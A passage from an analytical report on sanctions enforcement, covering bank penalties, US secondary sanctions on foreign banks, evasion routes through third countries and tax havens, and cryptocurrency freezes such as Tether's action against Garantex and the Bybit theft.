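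Standard Chartered settled twice over Iran. In 2012, it forfeited $227 million for moving money for Iranian, Sudanese, Libyan and Burmese clients. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Standard Chartered Bank Agrees to Forfeit $227 Million for Illegal Transactions*, the bank had told OFAC in 2003 that its instructions prohibited cover payments for sanctioned countries, even though it was using them at the time. The bank stated in the 2012 agreement that it had stopped taking new Iranian business in 2007.

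An unrelated investigation then found evidence of later payments. From 2007 to 2011, two Standard Chartered employees in Dubai helped an Iranian customer run front companies there, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Standard Chartered Bank Admits to Illegally Processing Transactions*. More than half of the roughly 9,500 payments went through because weak controls let customers request dollar transfers from inside sanctioned countries.

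These payments show that prosecutors first settled with the bank in 2012 without knowing the full extent of what it had done. They don't show that the first penalty failed to deter the bank, because they ended in 2011, a year before that settlement. The wider group of settlements in 2019 covered alleged failures up to 2014, some of which may have come after the first penalty.

BNP's case is clearer evidence that warnings can fail. When regulators criticised its New York branch in 2004, BNP moved the Sudanese payments to another American bank. In December 2005, American authorities fined the Dutch bank ABN AMRO $80 million for similar conduct. The next month, a BNP compliance officer wrote that "a risk which we thought was non-existent is becoming a little less so", but the payments continued.

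The size of the penalties at the time helps to explain this. A bank interested only in profit would break the rules if its gain exceeded the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. With BNP's gain of $70 million, the chance at which it would break even is:

$70 million ÷ $80 million = 88 percent, if it expects ABN AMRO's penalty

$70 million ÷ $8,973.6 million = 0.8 percent, if it expects the penalty it eventually paid

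Under this simple model, ABN AMRO's fine would have stopped BNP only if the bank thought it was almost certain to be caught, while the 2014 penalty would have stopped it even if it saw only a one in a hundred chance of being caught. The model leaves out damage to a bank's reputation and the risk that its staff go to prison. It also treats the bank as a single decision-maker, although the managers who wanted the Sudanese business would not have to pay the fine themselves.

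The Halkbank agreement may weaken the effect of those large penalties. The senators asked whether foreign banks would conclude that they could break sanctions as long as they pleased the president. A private bank has little reason to expect the same treatment, because it cannot offer a ceasefire, but a state-owned bank might expect it if its government has something that Washington wants. Sanctioned governments have good reason to look for such banks.

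## Foreign banks, secondary sanctions and payments through third countries

American prosecutors could charge Halkbank because a small part of Iran's money had passed through American banks. They have no such basis for charging a bank that processes a Russian customer's payment for machine parts in lira or yuan without going through an American bank. Since December 2023 the United States has threatened such banks with secondary sanctions, which are penalties for foreigners who deal with a sanctioned party outside the sanctioning state's own jurisdiction. Many banks were turning Russian business away by early 2024, almost a year before OFAC first used the new power. But a bank that refuses a payment does not freeze the money, so the customer keeps it and can try another bank.

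### Executive Order 14114

*Taking Additional Steps With Respect to the Russian Federation's Harmful Activities* (Federal Register, 2023), an order President Biden signed on 22 December 2023, lets the Treasury punish a foreign bank for any significant transaction on behalf of someone designated for working in Russia's technology, defence, construction, aerospace or manufacturing sectors. The Treasury can also punish a bank for any significant transaction, or a service of any size, that involves Russia's military-industrial base. It can close the bank's correspondent accounts in the United States, put strict conditions on them, or block all the bank's property there. The order also applies to insurers, card companies and gold dealers.

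A bank can face these sanctions without handling a dollar payment. The law firm Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024) notes that the power is meant for conduct wholly outside the United States. Many sanctions laws punish only those who act "knowingly", but this order left out that condition, as Psaledakis, Lawder and Shalal reported in *Exclusive-Treasury says US warning to banks slows Russia financial flows*. A bank could therefore lose its American accounts because a customer had deceived it.

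The Treasury can also act without notice because, according to the order, people can transfer money instantaneously and a warning would make the measures "ineffectual". A foreign bank blocked under this order might have no time to empty its American accounts, whereas Sberbank had thirty days in 2022.

At first, the threat of secondary sanctions covered dealings with about 1,200 Russian people and companies, according to the financial writer Koning (2024). Foreign banks could still serve other Russians, including many under American sanctions. On 12 June 2024, the U.S. Treasury extended the threat by redefining Russia's military-industrial base to include everyone blocked under its main Russia order. *As Russia Completes Transition to a Full War Economy* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2024), which announced the change, named VTB and Sberbank as examples.

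OFAC updated its list the same day with the addresses of Russian banks' offices in China, India and Kyrgyzstan. In July it added a warning of "secondary sanctions risk" to many Russian entries, according to The Volkov Law Group's *OFAC Amends SDN and SSI List Entries to Incorporate Secondary Sanctions Warnings*. Compliance officers at foreign banks could now see the risk when they looked up one of these entries.

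Under guidance that OFAC updated in June 2026, foreign banks can handle payments for food, medicine and existing civil nuclear projects without risking sanctions, and can generally do anything an American could do under a public licence. Some of these payments must pass through third countries. American banks cannot hold accounts for Sberbank, so when an American company makes a permitted payment to a Sberbank customer, its bank must send the money through an unsanctioned bank in another country. Permitted trade suffers if that bank refuses all Russian payments as too risky.

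### How banks in Turkey, the Gulf, Central Asia and China responded

Within weeks, at least two Chinese state banks began reviewing their Russian clients, and Turkish banks looked more closely at payments linked to Russia, according to press reports cited in Kenyon's *Secondary Sanctions*. By early 2024, banks in the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia were also delaying or refusing Russian payments, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted in *Impact of Recent US Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions*.

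Wally Adeyemo, the deputy Treasury secretary, told Reuters in late February that the Treasury's data showed a significant drop in money moving between Russia and countries such as Turkey, the Emirates and Kazakhstan. Large banks had asked for meetings to learn how to keep their access to the dollar. Adeyemo was defending his department's policy and gave no figures, but Turkish trade statistics are consistent with his claim.

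| Turkish exports to Russia | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $1.1 billion | $670 million | −39% |
| June | $956 million | $670 million | −30% |
| January to June | $5.8 billion | $4.16 billion | −28% |

The February figures come from *Turkey's Feb exports to Russia down 34% from year earlier* (Hayatsever, 2024). The article's text gives the fall as 33 percent, but the two export figures imply 39 percent. The other figures come from Turkey's statistical office, as reported in Ukrainska Pravda's *Türkiye's exports to Russia have fallen by almost 30%* (2024). The 2023 half-year total is calculated from the reported percentage fall.

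Turkey sold Russia about $1.6 billion less in six months than in the same period a year earlier. That figure covers all goods, many of them unrelated to weapons. Seven sources told Reuters that the US sanctions threat had disrupted or slowed some payments for Turkish exports and Russian oil, according to *Turkish-Russian trade cools amid fresh US sanctions threat* (2024). The US order did not explicitly target oil, so some banks seem to have held up payments that carried little legal risk.

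The threat to banks can't explain the whole fall. *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, reports that Turkish exports of goods useful to Russia's arms industry were already declining in 2023 as the United States sanctioned the companies that shipped them.

China's biggest banks had been cautious from the start. Chinese banks stopped issuing dollar letters of credit to Russian companies soon after the invasion, according to *Legal Brief Expanding Extraterritorial Reach of Russia Sanctions*, and two of the largest restricted finance for Russian commodities in 2022. In June 2024 Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, said that China's larger banks had tried to reduce their exposure to Russia, Global Trade Review reported in *US fires secondary sanctions warning to trade banks*. Many observers took that month's wider definition as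 a warning to China's smaller banks, according to Steptoe's *US Government Imposes New Sanctions and Novel Export Controls*.

Small banks are harder to frighten because they have less to lose. Adeyemo said that for the large banks, Russian business "pales in comparison" with their business in dollars. The simple model used for BNP works here too, with the loss of all dollar business as the penalty. A bank gains by serving Russian clients as long as the chance of being caught is below:

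profit from Russian clients ÷ profit from dollar business

In a hypothetical example, a national bank that earns $20 million from Russian clients and $2 billion from dollar business should drop the Russian clients if it sees more than a 1 percent chance of punishment. A border bank that earns $5 million from Russian clients and $4 million from dollar business would keep those clients even if punishment were certain. The example leaves out the reactions of other banks, which can make a sanctions listing much more expensive.

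### Keremet Bank and other listed banks

According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, OFAC first used the new power against a bank on 15 January 2025, almost 13 months after Biden signed the order. The target was Keremet Bank, a mid-sized lender in Kyrgyzstan that was more than 97 percent state-owned, according to Daryo's *US sanctions Kyrgyzstan's Keremet Bank* (2025). The Treasury accused Keremet of making cross-border transfers for Promsvyazbank, the Russian state bank that finances large defence contracts.

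The Treasury said Keremet had worked with Promsvyazbank since at least the summer of 2024 (Interfax, 2025). It therefore handled these payments for about half a year before OFAC blocked it. The arrangement seems to have begun around the time OFAC published Promsvyazbank's address in Bishkek, the Kyrgyz capital, and threatened any foreign bank that served it.

Reuters reported in *Kyrgyz lender Keremet Bank to appeal after being hit with US sanctions* that Keremet said it was operating normally and would appeal. Its cardholders could withdraw their money at branches or move it to cards on the national payment system. The Kyrgyz central bank said the sanctions had not affected the stability of the currency market. It had good reason to reassure the public, but the listing evidently caused no general panic.

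Keremet's entry on the SDN List carries the secondary sanctions warning. A Kazakh bank that keeps dealing with Keremet therefore risks losing its American accounts, even if it has never had a Russian customer. This risk gives other banks a reason to stop dealing with a listed bank, even if the United States has no legal power over them.

Britain followed on 24 February by freezing Keremet's assets and restricting its correspondent banking, according to the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Financial Sanctions Update* (2025). The 40-day gap gave Keremet time to withdraw any money it had in London, much as the oligarchs had gained time when governments listed them on different dates. In August 2025 Britain froze the assets of another Kyrgyz lender, Capital Bank of Central Asia, under sanctions that also covered the network behind a rouble-backed crypto token.

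That July, the EU barred European companies from dealing with two small Chinese banks near the Russian border, Heihe Rural Commercial Bank and Suifenhe Rural Commercial Bank. Each of these four banks is too small for its loss to disrupt its country's trade with the West.

### The routes that replaced the large banks

Russian buyers can buy goods through a company in another country. According to the Treasury's June 2024 announcement, Newton-ITM, a Russian supplier of metalworking equipment, bought machine tools through a Kyrgyz company that posed as the final user, while firms in Turkey, China and Hong Kong helped with the shipping. A bank handling such a payment might see only an ordinary sale to Kyrgyzstan. It could still be punished, because the order doesn't require that the bank knew about the Russian buyer, so it has a reason to question every Kyrgyz buyer of machine tools.

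Exporters use intermediaries too. The Treasury said that an employee of the Russian gold producer Polyus and an associate in Hong Kong had sold Russian gold through front companies there and in the Emirates. The companies turned the proceeds into ordinary currency and cryptocurrency and sent payments back to Russia through foreign banks.

Another method, called netting, avoids most cross-border payments. Russia and China set up "regional clearing platforms", companies on each side of the border that act as counterparties for trade in sensitive goods, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US targets China-Russia sanctions evasion scheme with new measures*. Suppose a Russian factory owes a Chinese toolmaker 100 million yuan, and a Chinese sawmill owes a Russian timber company 90 million. The factory pays the Russian platform in roubles, and that platform pays the timber company. The sawmill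 pays the Chinese platform, which pays the toolmaker. Only the difference has to cross the border:

100 million − 90 million = 10 million yuan

A foreign bank then handles only a tenth of the money it otherwise would have, or none if the platforms carry the balance forward. Europe's INSTEX used the same principle for trade with Iran but failed because too few companies were willing to take part. The Russian platforms had more support, including from Sberbank, Alfa-Bank and three other sanctioned Russian banks. The United States sanctioned members of the scheme on the same day as Keremet. Willkie (2025) reported that it also redesignated nearly 100 Russian entities under an older order, which makes secondary sanctions mandatory for foreigners who knowingly handle significant transactions for them.

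Paying in yuan removes the need for a dollar account but still requires a Chinese bank willing to handle the payment. China's payment system, CIPS, now processes more than $100 billion a day, about twice its daily average in 2021, according to CSIS. Most of that is unrelated to Russia, so the figure shows only that CIPS has the capacity to handle Russian trade.

These routes cost more than a direct transfer. Front companies take a margin, and the longer chains of banks that Matvos and Neiman found add fees. A company that uses netting may have to wait until someone owes a matching amount in the other direction. CSIS concludes that sanctions as a whole raised Russia's procurement costs and kept it from some of the better Western technology, but it does not separately estimate the cost of the financial sanctions.

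### Leakage through banks' foreign branches

Economists had measured leakage through third countries before 2022. *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2018) uses confidential Bundesbank records of German banks' loans and other assets in each foreign country from 2002 to 2015. The records count each bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries separately, so the researchers could see whether business moved from a bank's German offices to an affiliate abroad.

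The study compares bank lending to sanctioned countries with lending to other countries, before and after eleven sets of EU sanctions. It allows for anything that affected all lending to a country in a given month, such as a recession there, and anything that affected all of one bank's foreign lending, such as losses in the 2008 financial crisis.

| Location of the German bank or affiliate | Change in assets in sanctioned countries |
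|---|---|
| Germany | −38% |
| All foreign affiliates, on average | no clear change |
| FATF members, including Germany | −27% |
| Outside FATF | +66% |

The increase outside FATF, the body that sets standards against money laundering, looks alarming but started from very little. At the end of 2015, affiliates there held 2.6 percent of all the assets that German banks' foreign affiliates had in sanctioned countries. If sanctions had raised that share by 66 percent, the extra business came to about:

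2.6 − (2.6 ÷ 1.66) = 1.0 percent of all affiliates' assets in sanctioned countries

More importantly, German banks' foreign affiliates did not, on average, cut back in sanctioned countries at all. Throughout the period they held at least a third as much there as their parents in Germany did. The records also cover lending within each banking group from 2009 onwards, and in those years German parents tended to send more money to affiliates that had begun doing business in sanctioned countries.

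The published version, by Efing, Goldbach and colleagues (2023), found that affiliates increased lending even in some countries that had adopted the same sanctions but had weak institutions and anti-crime policies. *Financial sanctions*, the researchers' article in The Conversation, reports that affiliates outside FATF increased their positions by 95 percent relative to German banks inside it, and that those in countries on FATF's blacklist increased theirs by 151 percent. These figures are larger partly because the comparison banks were cutting their positions.

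These findings don't prove that German banks broke the law. The records don't name borrowers, and most people and companies in a sanctioned country are not under sanctions themselves. The researchers suggest that banks may have moved legal business to places where the paperwork was cheaper. The result is still worrying for asset freezes, because a target could use the same channel if it found a careless or dishonest branch.

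The size of the coalition made a clear difference. Business shifted between German banks' locations after EU-only sanctions, but the researchers found no such shift after UN sanctions. Besedes, Goldbach and Nitsch (2017), in *You're Banned! The Effect of Sanctions on German Cross-Border Financial Flows*, found the same pattern in payments between Germany and other countries, with flows to and from the target's main trading partners rising after EU-only sanctions. Executive Order 14114 is meant to secure the level of compliance that a UN embargo would bring, without the UN's agreement.

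### Leakage to tax havens

Targets can also move their savings to countries that ask few questions. Kavakli, Marcolongo and Zambiasi (2025), in *Sanction Havens*, a draft paper, studied bank deposits that residents of about 200 countries held in 30 others, eight of them tax havens. For each depositor country and year, they compared deposits in havens with deposits elsewhere:

deposits = exp(β × haven × severity + other effects) + error

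Haven is 1 for a tax haven and 0 for any other place. Severity is the sanctioning countries' share of world GDP. The other terms control for anything that affected the depositor country or the receiving country as a whole in that year, and for lasting ties between the two. Money that people send abroad because of a war therefore doesn't count as an effect of sanctions unless the war also makes them prefer havens.

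The researchers estimated β at 0.549. If the whole world imposed sanctions, deposits in havens would rise by about 73 percent relative to deposits elsewhere (e^0.549 ≈ 1.73). The median coalition had 54 percent of world GDP, which by the same formula implies a rise of about 34 percent, slightly above the 28 percent in the draft. Leaked company records also showed heavily sanctioned countries setting up about 70 percent more offshore companies.

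Havens that had formally joined the sanctions attracted just as much of this money as those that had not, and FATF membership made no difference either. The draft found that havens lost their appeal only when the United States organised the sanctions rather than merely joining them.

Their coefficients support this conclusion mainly for broad coalitions. For sanctions led by the United States, the combined effect on havens is:

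0.298 + (1.040 − 1.379) × severity

At a severity of 0.25, roughly that of the United States acting alone, the estimated effect is 0.213, or 24 percent more money in havens relative to other places. The effect falls to zero only when the coalition has about 88 percent of world GDP. The estimate for the years after 2001 is smaller and less certain, so American leadership may have become more effective as the Treasury gained powers over foreign banks.

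*Bypassing Sanctions* (Langenmayr, Tovmasyan and Vosseler, 2025) did find leakage under American sanctions, using quarterly data from the same source for sanctions imposed between 1996 and 2015. After the United States sanctioned individuals in a country, that country's deposits in tax havens rose by about 18 percent, mostly in the quarters right after the announcement. After financial sanctions on a whole economy, these deposits fell by about 30 percent, probably because people had to bring money home.

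The contrast fits the Russian record. In 2014 Western governments mainly targeted individuals and particular companies, and Russian deposits in havens rose about 15 percent above those of a comparison group weighted to resemble Russia. People not yet listed could see that they might be next. Langenmayr and colleagues also looked for sanctioned people in the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore company records. They found relatively few, but most of those people had set up their offshore companies years before the sanctions and so could use an existing account.

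*Breaking Bad Sanctions* (2025), which covers 205 countries and territories from 2000 to 2018, also found a strong link between sanctions and money moving to havens. But all three studies rely on the same banking statistics, which record only the immediate owner of a deposit. If a Russian keeps money in Switzerland through a Panamanian company, the deposit counts as Panamanian. The statistics also leave out shares, property and cryptocurrency. They probably understate how much money moved, and they can't show how much of it belonged to people whose assets any government wanted to freeze.

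### Whether the threat to banks wears off

Kenyon argues that the threat of secondary sanctions works even when it isn't carried out, because large banks will not risk their access to the dollar. The best evidence comes from the 13 months before the first listing. OFAC had not punished any bank under the order when Turkish exports fell, and exports were still down 30 percent in June, so the banks' fear had not faded in the first six months. By October 2024, a Russian diplomat was complaining that Indian banks had become wary too.

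Sceptics reply that trade continued by other routes. GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership* reports that several months after the threat began, Russia's trade with large developing economies was still growing and its fossil fuel exports to China, India, Turkey and Brazil were rising steadily. This is weak evidence about the order's effect, because the order was aimed at military supplies and did not explicitly target energy.

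CSIS has better evidence because it tracked sensitive goods. As Turkish exports of these goods fell, exports from India rose, and then exports from other countries. The total passing through such intermediaries declined, but the timing only loosely matched particular secondary sanctions. CSIS also found that Russia's total imports of sensitive goods had largely recovered within a year of the invasion, mainly because of China and Hong Kong. That recovery came before the order, so it shows how much trade the order had to stop, not how the banks responded to it.

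Keremet's case supports the sceptics on small banks. It allegedly began working for Promsvyazbank just as the threat to larger banks increased, and OFAC took months to list it. If Russia can find a similar bank every six months, listing them one at a time will delay payments without stopping them. But this is only one case, and a small bank cannot easily handle the volume that a large one did.

The threat therefore seems to have kept deterring banks that valued their dollar business, while some of the trade moved to banks and countries that valued it less, so the United States had to keep widening its range of targets. According to CSIS, people and companies outside Russia made up just over 5 percent of US sanctions listings related to Russia in 2022 and about a third in 2025, though most of them were not banks.

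The US government still considers the provision on foreign banks worth using, and in May 2026 copied it into a new order on Cuba. European companies do much of the trade in sensitive goods with Cuba, and an EU law forbids them to comply with certain US sanctions on the country. If the EU extends that law to the new order, a bank in Madrid could be penalised at home for complying with the order or lose its New York accounts for refusing.

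## Freezing cryptocurrency: Garantex and the stablecoin issuers

When foreign banks began to refuse Russian payments, some traders turned to cryptocurrency, where a payment may not need a bank. A state can freeze crypto only if somebody other than the owner controls it. The Russian exchange Garantex kept trading for almost three years after OFAC listed it. It suspended its services in March 2025, after Tether, a private company, disabled about $28 million in Garantex's wallets. Tether issues USDT, the largest stablecoin (a crypto token meant to keep the value of a currency, in this case the dollar).

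### Who can freeze what

A crypto holding is recorded at an address on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Anyone who has the address's private key, a secret number, can move the money at any time.

Most customers of an exchange don't have the private keys to their coins. The exchange keeps the coins at its own addresses and records what it owes each customer, much as a bank does. It can lock a customer's balance immediately, and a government can order an exchange within its jurisdiction to do so.

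A stablecoin issuer can disable tokens even if the owner holds the key. *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021) explains that the software behind USDT and USDC, a token issued by the American company Circle, contains a blacklist. An address on the list can no longer send the token, although it can still receive USDT. The issuer doesn't need to know who the owner is or where they live. But blacklisting the address of a shared pool freezes the tokens of everyone who keeps them there.

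Bitcoin and ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, have no issuer. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the systems that move assets between blockchains, lists exchanges, token operators and the validators who confirm a blockchain's transactions among those able to freeze assets. A few validators might agree to stop a payment on a small blockchain, but any miner who disagrees can put the payment through on Bitcoin. In practice, a state that wants to stop someone from spending bitcoin has to get the owner's key or wait for the coins to reach an exchange that will obey its orders.

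OFAC lists bitcoin addresses, which forbids Americans to deal with them. *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem* (2024) found that seven entities moved funds within seven days of being listed. Entities in the sanctions category with the most members made 305 transactions worth about $3 million after OFAC listed them. That sum is small, but it covers only the addresses that researchers could tie to a listed entity.

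### Garantex after its listing

OFAC sanctioned the exchange Garantex on 5 April 2022 (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Russia-Based Hydra, World’s Largest Darknet Market*). OFAC accused Garantex of handling money for ransomware gangs and for Hydra, a marketplace for drugs and other illegal goods.

The listing included three of Garantex's addresses, which held very little. According to The Block's *US sanctions world's largest darknet market and linked Russian crypto exchange*, one had received less than 0.01 bitcoin in total. Another had never held more than $4,800. The third had processed 64.65 bitcoin, then worth nearly $3 million, but this was its total traffic, not its balance. An exchange can open new addresses at any time, so a bank that screened only for these three would have caught almost none of Garantex's business.

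Garantex processed at least $96 billion between April 2019 and its seizure in March 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*. The department did not say how much of this came after the listing. The total works out at about $44 million a day, and at that average pace Garantex would have handled some $47 billion in the 1,066 days between the listing and the seizure:

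$44.3 million × 1,066 = $47.2 billion

The true figure could be well above or below that. Prosecutors also allege that the operators redesigned the exchange so that American businesses would unknowingly deal with it, which means some of this money passed through companies that were trying to obey the sanctions.

### The freeze and seizure of March 2025

Tether did not adopt a general policy of freezing addresses on OFAC's list until December 2023, 20 months after OFAC listed Garantex. The exchange kept operating for another 15 months. On 6 March 2025, Reuters (2025) reported that Garantex had suspended its services because Tether had blocked wallets holding more than 2.5 billion roubles ($28 million).

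That day the US Secret Service seized three of Garantex's website addresses, and police in Germany and Finland seized its servers. The Justice Department thanked Tether for its help and announced that American authorities had frozen more than $26 million. The department's figure and Garantex's probably cover mostly the same money.

The authorities had kept their preparations quiet. Prosecutors filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) of two of the operators, Aleksej Besciokov and Aleksandr Mira Serda, under seal in February, and investigators already had earlier copies of the exchange's servers. But the EU publicly sanctioned Garantex on 24 February, ten days before the seizure. This probably made little difference, because long-standing American sanctions had already given Garantex ample warning.

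The $96 billion, like BNP Paribas's Sudanese payments, is a flow rather than a balance, so comparing the $26 million with it does not show how much escaped. The $26 million is equivalent to about 14 hours of Garantex's average business. Calculating leakage would require knowing how much the exchange held that morning, and the American authorities have not published a figure.

### Grinex and the rouble token

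Grinex, an exchange registered in Kyrgyzstan, opened shortly after the seizure, and Garantex moved customers' funds to it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department of the Treasury imposed sanctions on Garantex, Grinex, Executives*. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* found that Grinex had already moved billions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency. OFAC listed Grinex on 14 August, 161 days after the seizure.

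Grinex dealt in A7A5, a token tied to the rouble. The Kyrgyz company Old Vector issues it for A7, a payments network that the Russian state bank Promsvyazbank and the fugitive Moldovan businessman Ilan Shor set up in late 2024. Old Vector has no reason to freeze tokens at the US government's request, so Western governments can't use the method that worked on Garantex. But foreign suppliers are unlikely to want a rouble token, so Russian buyers may still have to exchange A7A5 for USDT, which Tether can freeze.

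OFAC sanctioned A7 and Old Vector on the same day as Grinex, and the EU banned transactions in A7A5 that October. In July 2026 the EU also sanctioned two A7 companies, Promsvyazbank's deputy chairman and A7A5's chief, Leonid Shumakov. In October 2026 OFAC designated A7 as a transnational criminal organisation and FinCEN proposed banning certain transfers that involve its agents, according to The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026). The agents are companies in third countries that disguise payments as ordinary trade, much like the intermediaries that Russian importers use for bank payments.

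| Step | Latency | Value frozen | Known leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFAC lists Garantex, April 2022 | none for Americans | almost nothing at the listed addresses | perhaps $47 billion in later transactions |
| Tether blocks Garantex's wallets, March 2025 | 35 months after OFAC's listing, 10 days after the EU's | about $28 million | customer funds moved to Grinex, amount unpublished |
| OFAC lists Grinex and A7, August 2025 | 161 days after the seizure | unpublished | billions of dollars in transactions on Grinex |
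| OFAC designates A7 again, October 2026 | nearly 14 months after its first listing | unpublished | over $17 billion through A7's agents, January 2025 to June 2026 |

Most of the sums in the last column are also flows. A7 claims to have processed 7.5 trillion roubles ($89.5 billion), equivalent to about 13 percent of Russia's foreign trade in 2025. It is advertising for customers, so it has a strong incentive to overstate the figure.

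Grinex attributed its closure in April 2026 to a $13.74 million hack, which it blamed on Western intelligence agencies, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Grinex had a motive to blame a theft, since it owed its customers the money. In the same statement, quoted by The Insider, it complained that its wallets had been subject to blocking ever since it opened, so issuers or other exchanges had evidently been freezing some of its funds.

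Other parts of the old business also survived. The Russian branch of Transparency International, now in exile, linked Garantex to a payments firm called Exved and to MKAN Coin, a crypto-to-cash service with branches in Spain, Brazil and Thailand, according to ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils* (2025). Exved's agent gave the researchers a wallet address that had processed more than $112 million. Their contact with Exved began in October 2024, before the seizure, so that sum doesn't measure how much money escaped it.

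Arrests have had limited success too. Besciokov was in an Indian jail awaiting extradition when he died in August 2025. Mira Serda was still free that month, when the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction (Bruce, 2025, *U.S. Targets Cryptocurrency Exchange, Offering Rewards Totaling Up To $6 Million*).

### How quickly issuers freeze tokens

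Issuers can act within hours when they choose to. Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC on 8 August 2022, the day OFAC listed the addresses of Tornado Cash, a service for concealing the origin of cryptocurrency. Tether declined to freeze the listed addresses at the time, saying no authority had asked it to.

The best data come from *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which covers every freeze of USDT and USDC on Ethereum, one of the main blockchains for both, from November 2017 to August 2025. It counts $1.41 billion of frozen USDT at 1,990 addresses and $108 million of frozen USDC at 123, excluding test cases, reversed freezes and addresses that had never held the token. Tether also issues USDT on other blockchains, so the total it has frozen is higher. In January 2026 it froze $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company, equal to about an eighth of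 the frozen USDT in the Ethereum study. This was its largest freeze to that date, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026).

At least 7.3 percent of the frozen USDT addresses and 18.7 percent of the frozen USDC addresses were empty when the freeze took effect. Including those empty addresses, about 20 percent of the USDT addresses and 24 percent of the USDC addresses held less than $1,000.

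| Time before the freeze | Groups of transfers | Value that left |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 minutes | 9 | $26 million |
| 4 minutes to 26.5 hours | 504 | $181 million |
| 26.5 hours to 88 days | 6,331 | $1,628 million |

About $207 million left in the last 26.5 hours. Compared with the $1,520 million that the issuers froze, that is a leakage of:

$207 million ÷ ($207 million + $1,520 million) = 12 percent

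Wu and colleagues call all these transfers evasion, which is too strong. They counted any transfer of at least $1,000 that moved at least a tenth of the address's funds, and many owners must have been making ordinary payments, unaware that a freeze was coming. This objection is strongest for the $1.6 billion that left over the previous three months and weaker for the nine last-minute cases, where the median amount was $3.8 million, more than 50 times the median for earlier transfers.

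Freeze requests are seldom public, so only the issuers and the authorities can measure the full time from request to freeze. For USDT, the researchers could see the last part of it, from the first recorded approval inside Tether until the freeze took effect. Money left during this delay in 116 cases, $73.7 million in all, and the median delay was 5.3 hours. Tether could have frozen at most about 5 percent more USDT by eliminating the delay, which Circle's procedure does not have.

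Issuers have an advantage over banks that screen the SDN List because they can often freeze a target's money without first announcing the target. Only 41 of the 2,113 addresses in the study matched OFAC's list, and another 139 appeared in court records. Most of the other freezes have no public explanation, although several hundred of the addresses showed signs of fraud. Owners of such addresses have no official website to watch for warning of a freeze. This secrecy also makes mistaken freezes harder to challenge.

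The number of frozen addresses has grown quickly. By mid-2021 Tether had blacklisted 449 addresses on Ethereum and Circle had blacklisted eight. By August 2025 the unfiltered totals were 2,418 for Tether and 341 for Circle. The GENIUS Act, an American law passed in July 2025, requires the stablecoin issuers it covers to be able to freeze tokens and to comply with lawful orders to do so.

### The Bybit theft

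On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI blamed North Korea five days later and asked exchanges and other crypto businesses to block the money. Because the blockchain is public, anyone could watch the stolen coins move from the first hour. Almost all of them were ether or tokens that the thieves could exchange for ether, which has no issuer that could freeze it.

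Within two days, Bybit announced that other companies had helped it freeze $42.89 million, a little under 3 percent of the total stolen. The companies that could freeze funds acted quickly but controlled very little of the money. Nearly all of the frozen amount appears to have been a token called cmETH, whose operator recovered the 15,000 units the hackers had stolen. Tether froze about $181,000 of USDT.

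Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, later published two breakdowns of the stolen funds.

| Date | Still traceable | Trail lost | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2025 | 88.87% | 7.59% | 3.54% |
| 21 April 2025 | 68.57% | 27.59% | 3.84% |

In a month, investigators lost track of another fifth of the money, while the frozen share rose by 0.3 percentage points. By the second date, the thieves had converted most of the ether into bitcoin and spread it over thousands of addresses. Zhou was trying to reassure customers and was offering rewards for help with freezing the funds, so he had no motive to understate how much had been frozen. Even by his figures, more than 96 percent of the money had not been frozen, though the whole industry was watching it.

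### Van Loon v. Treasury

Tornado Cash is software that pools many users' deposits so that outsiders can't easily tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. OFAC put it on the SDN List in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users, backed by the American exchange Coinbase, sued. They said they had lawful reasons for wanting privacy and that OFAC had exceeded its powers by sanctioning software.

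The blocking power in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies only to property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court in New Orleans held on 26 November 2024 that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody could own them. The owner of something can keep others from using it, but not even the developers could switch these programs off or turn a user away. A procedure involving more than a thousand volunteers had permanently removed anyone's ability to alter them.

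The Treasury had relied on its own broad definition of property, which includes contracts and services. The court replied that a contract needs at least two parties and that nobody was performing a service when a user ran the program. It acknowledged that this left a gap in the law, given North Korea's use of the software, but said Congress would have to close it.

The ruling covers only programs that nobody can change, which is narrower than some of its supporters suggested. OFAC can still sanction the people who build or use these programs and block those people's coins. It also has a stronger legal basis for acting on stablecoins, because the issuer keeps control of the software and can obey an order.

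OFAC removed Tornado Cash from the SDN List on 21 March 2025 but kept co-founder Roman Semenov on it. The Treasury then argued that the lawsuit was moot. A district judge in Texas disagreed in April, declared the original designation unlawful and barred OFAC from enforcing it again.

Before OFAC listed Tornado Cash in August 2022, people made more than 3,800 deposits and 2,200 withdrawals a week through it on Ethereum, according to *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025). Within a month of the listing, activity had fallen by more than 90 percent on all three blockchains in the study, and it did not recover after OFAC removed the listing.

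The paper goes too far in concluding that legal and reputational signals alone can disable such a tool. Dutch police arrested one of the developers two days after OFAC's designation, and the arrest may have frightened users as much as the designation did. The figures also count transactions, so a few users moving large sums would barely affect them. The programs never stopped working, and the people who kept using them were presumably those who cared least about American law.

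## What share of targeted wealth is actually frozen

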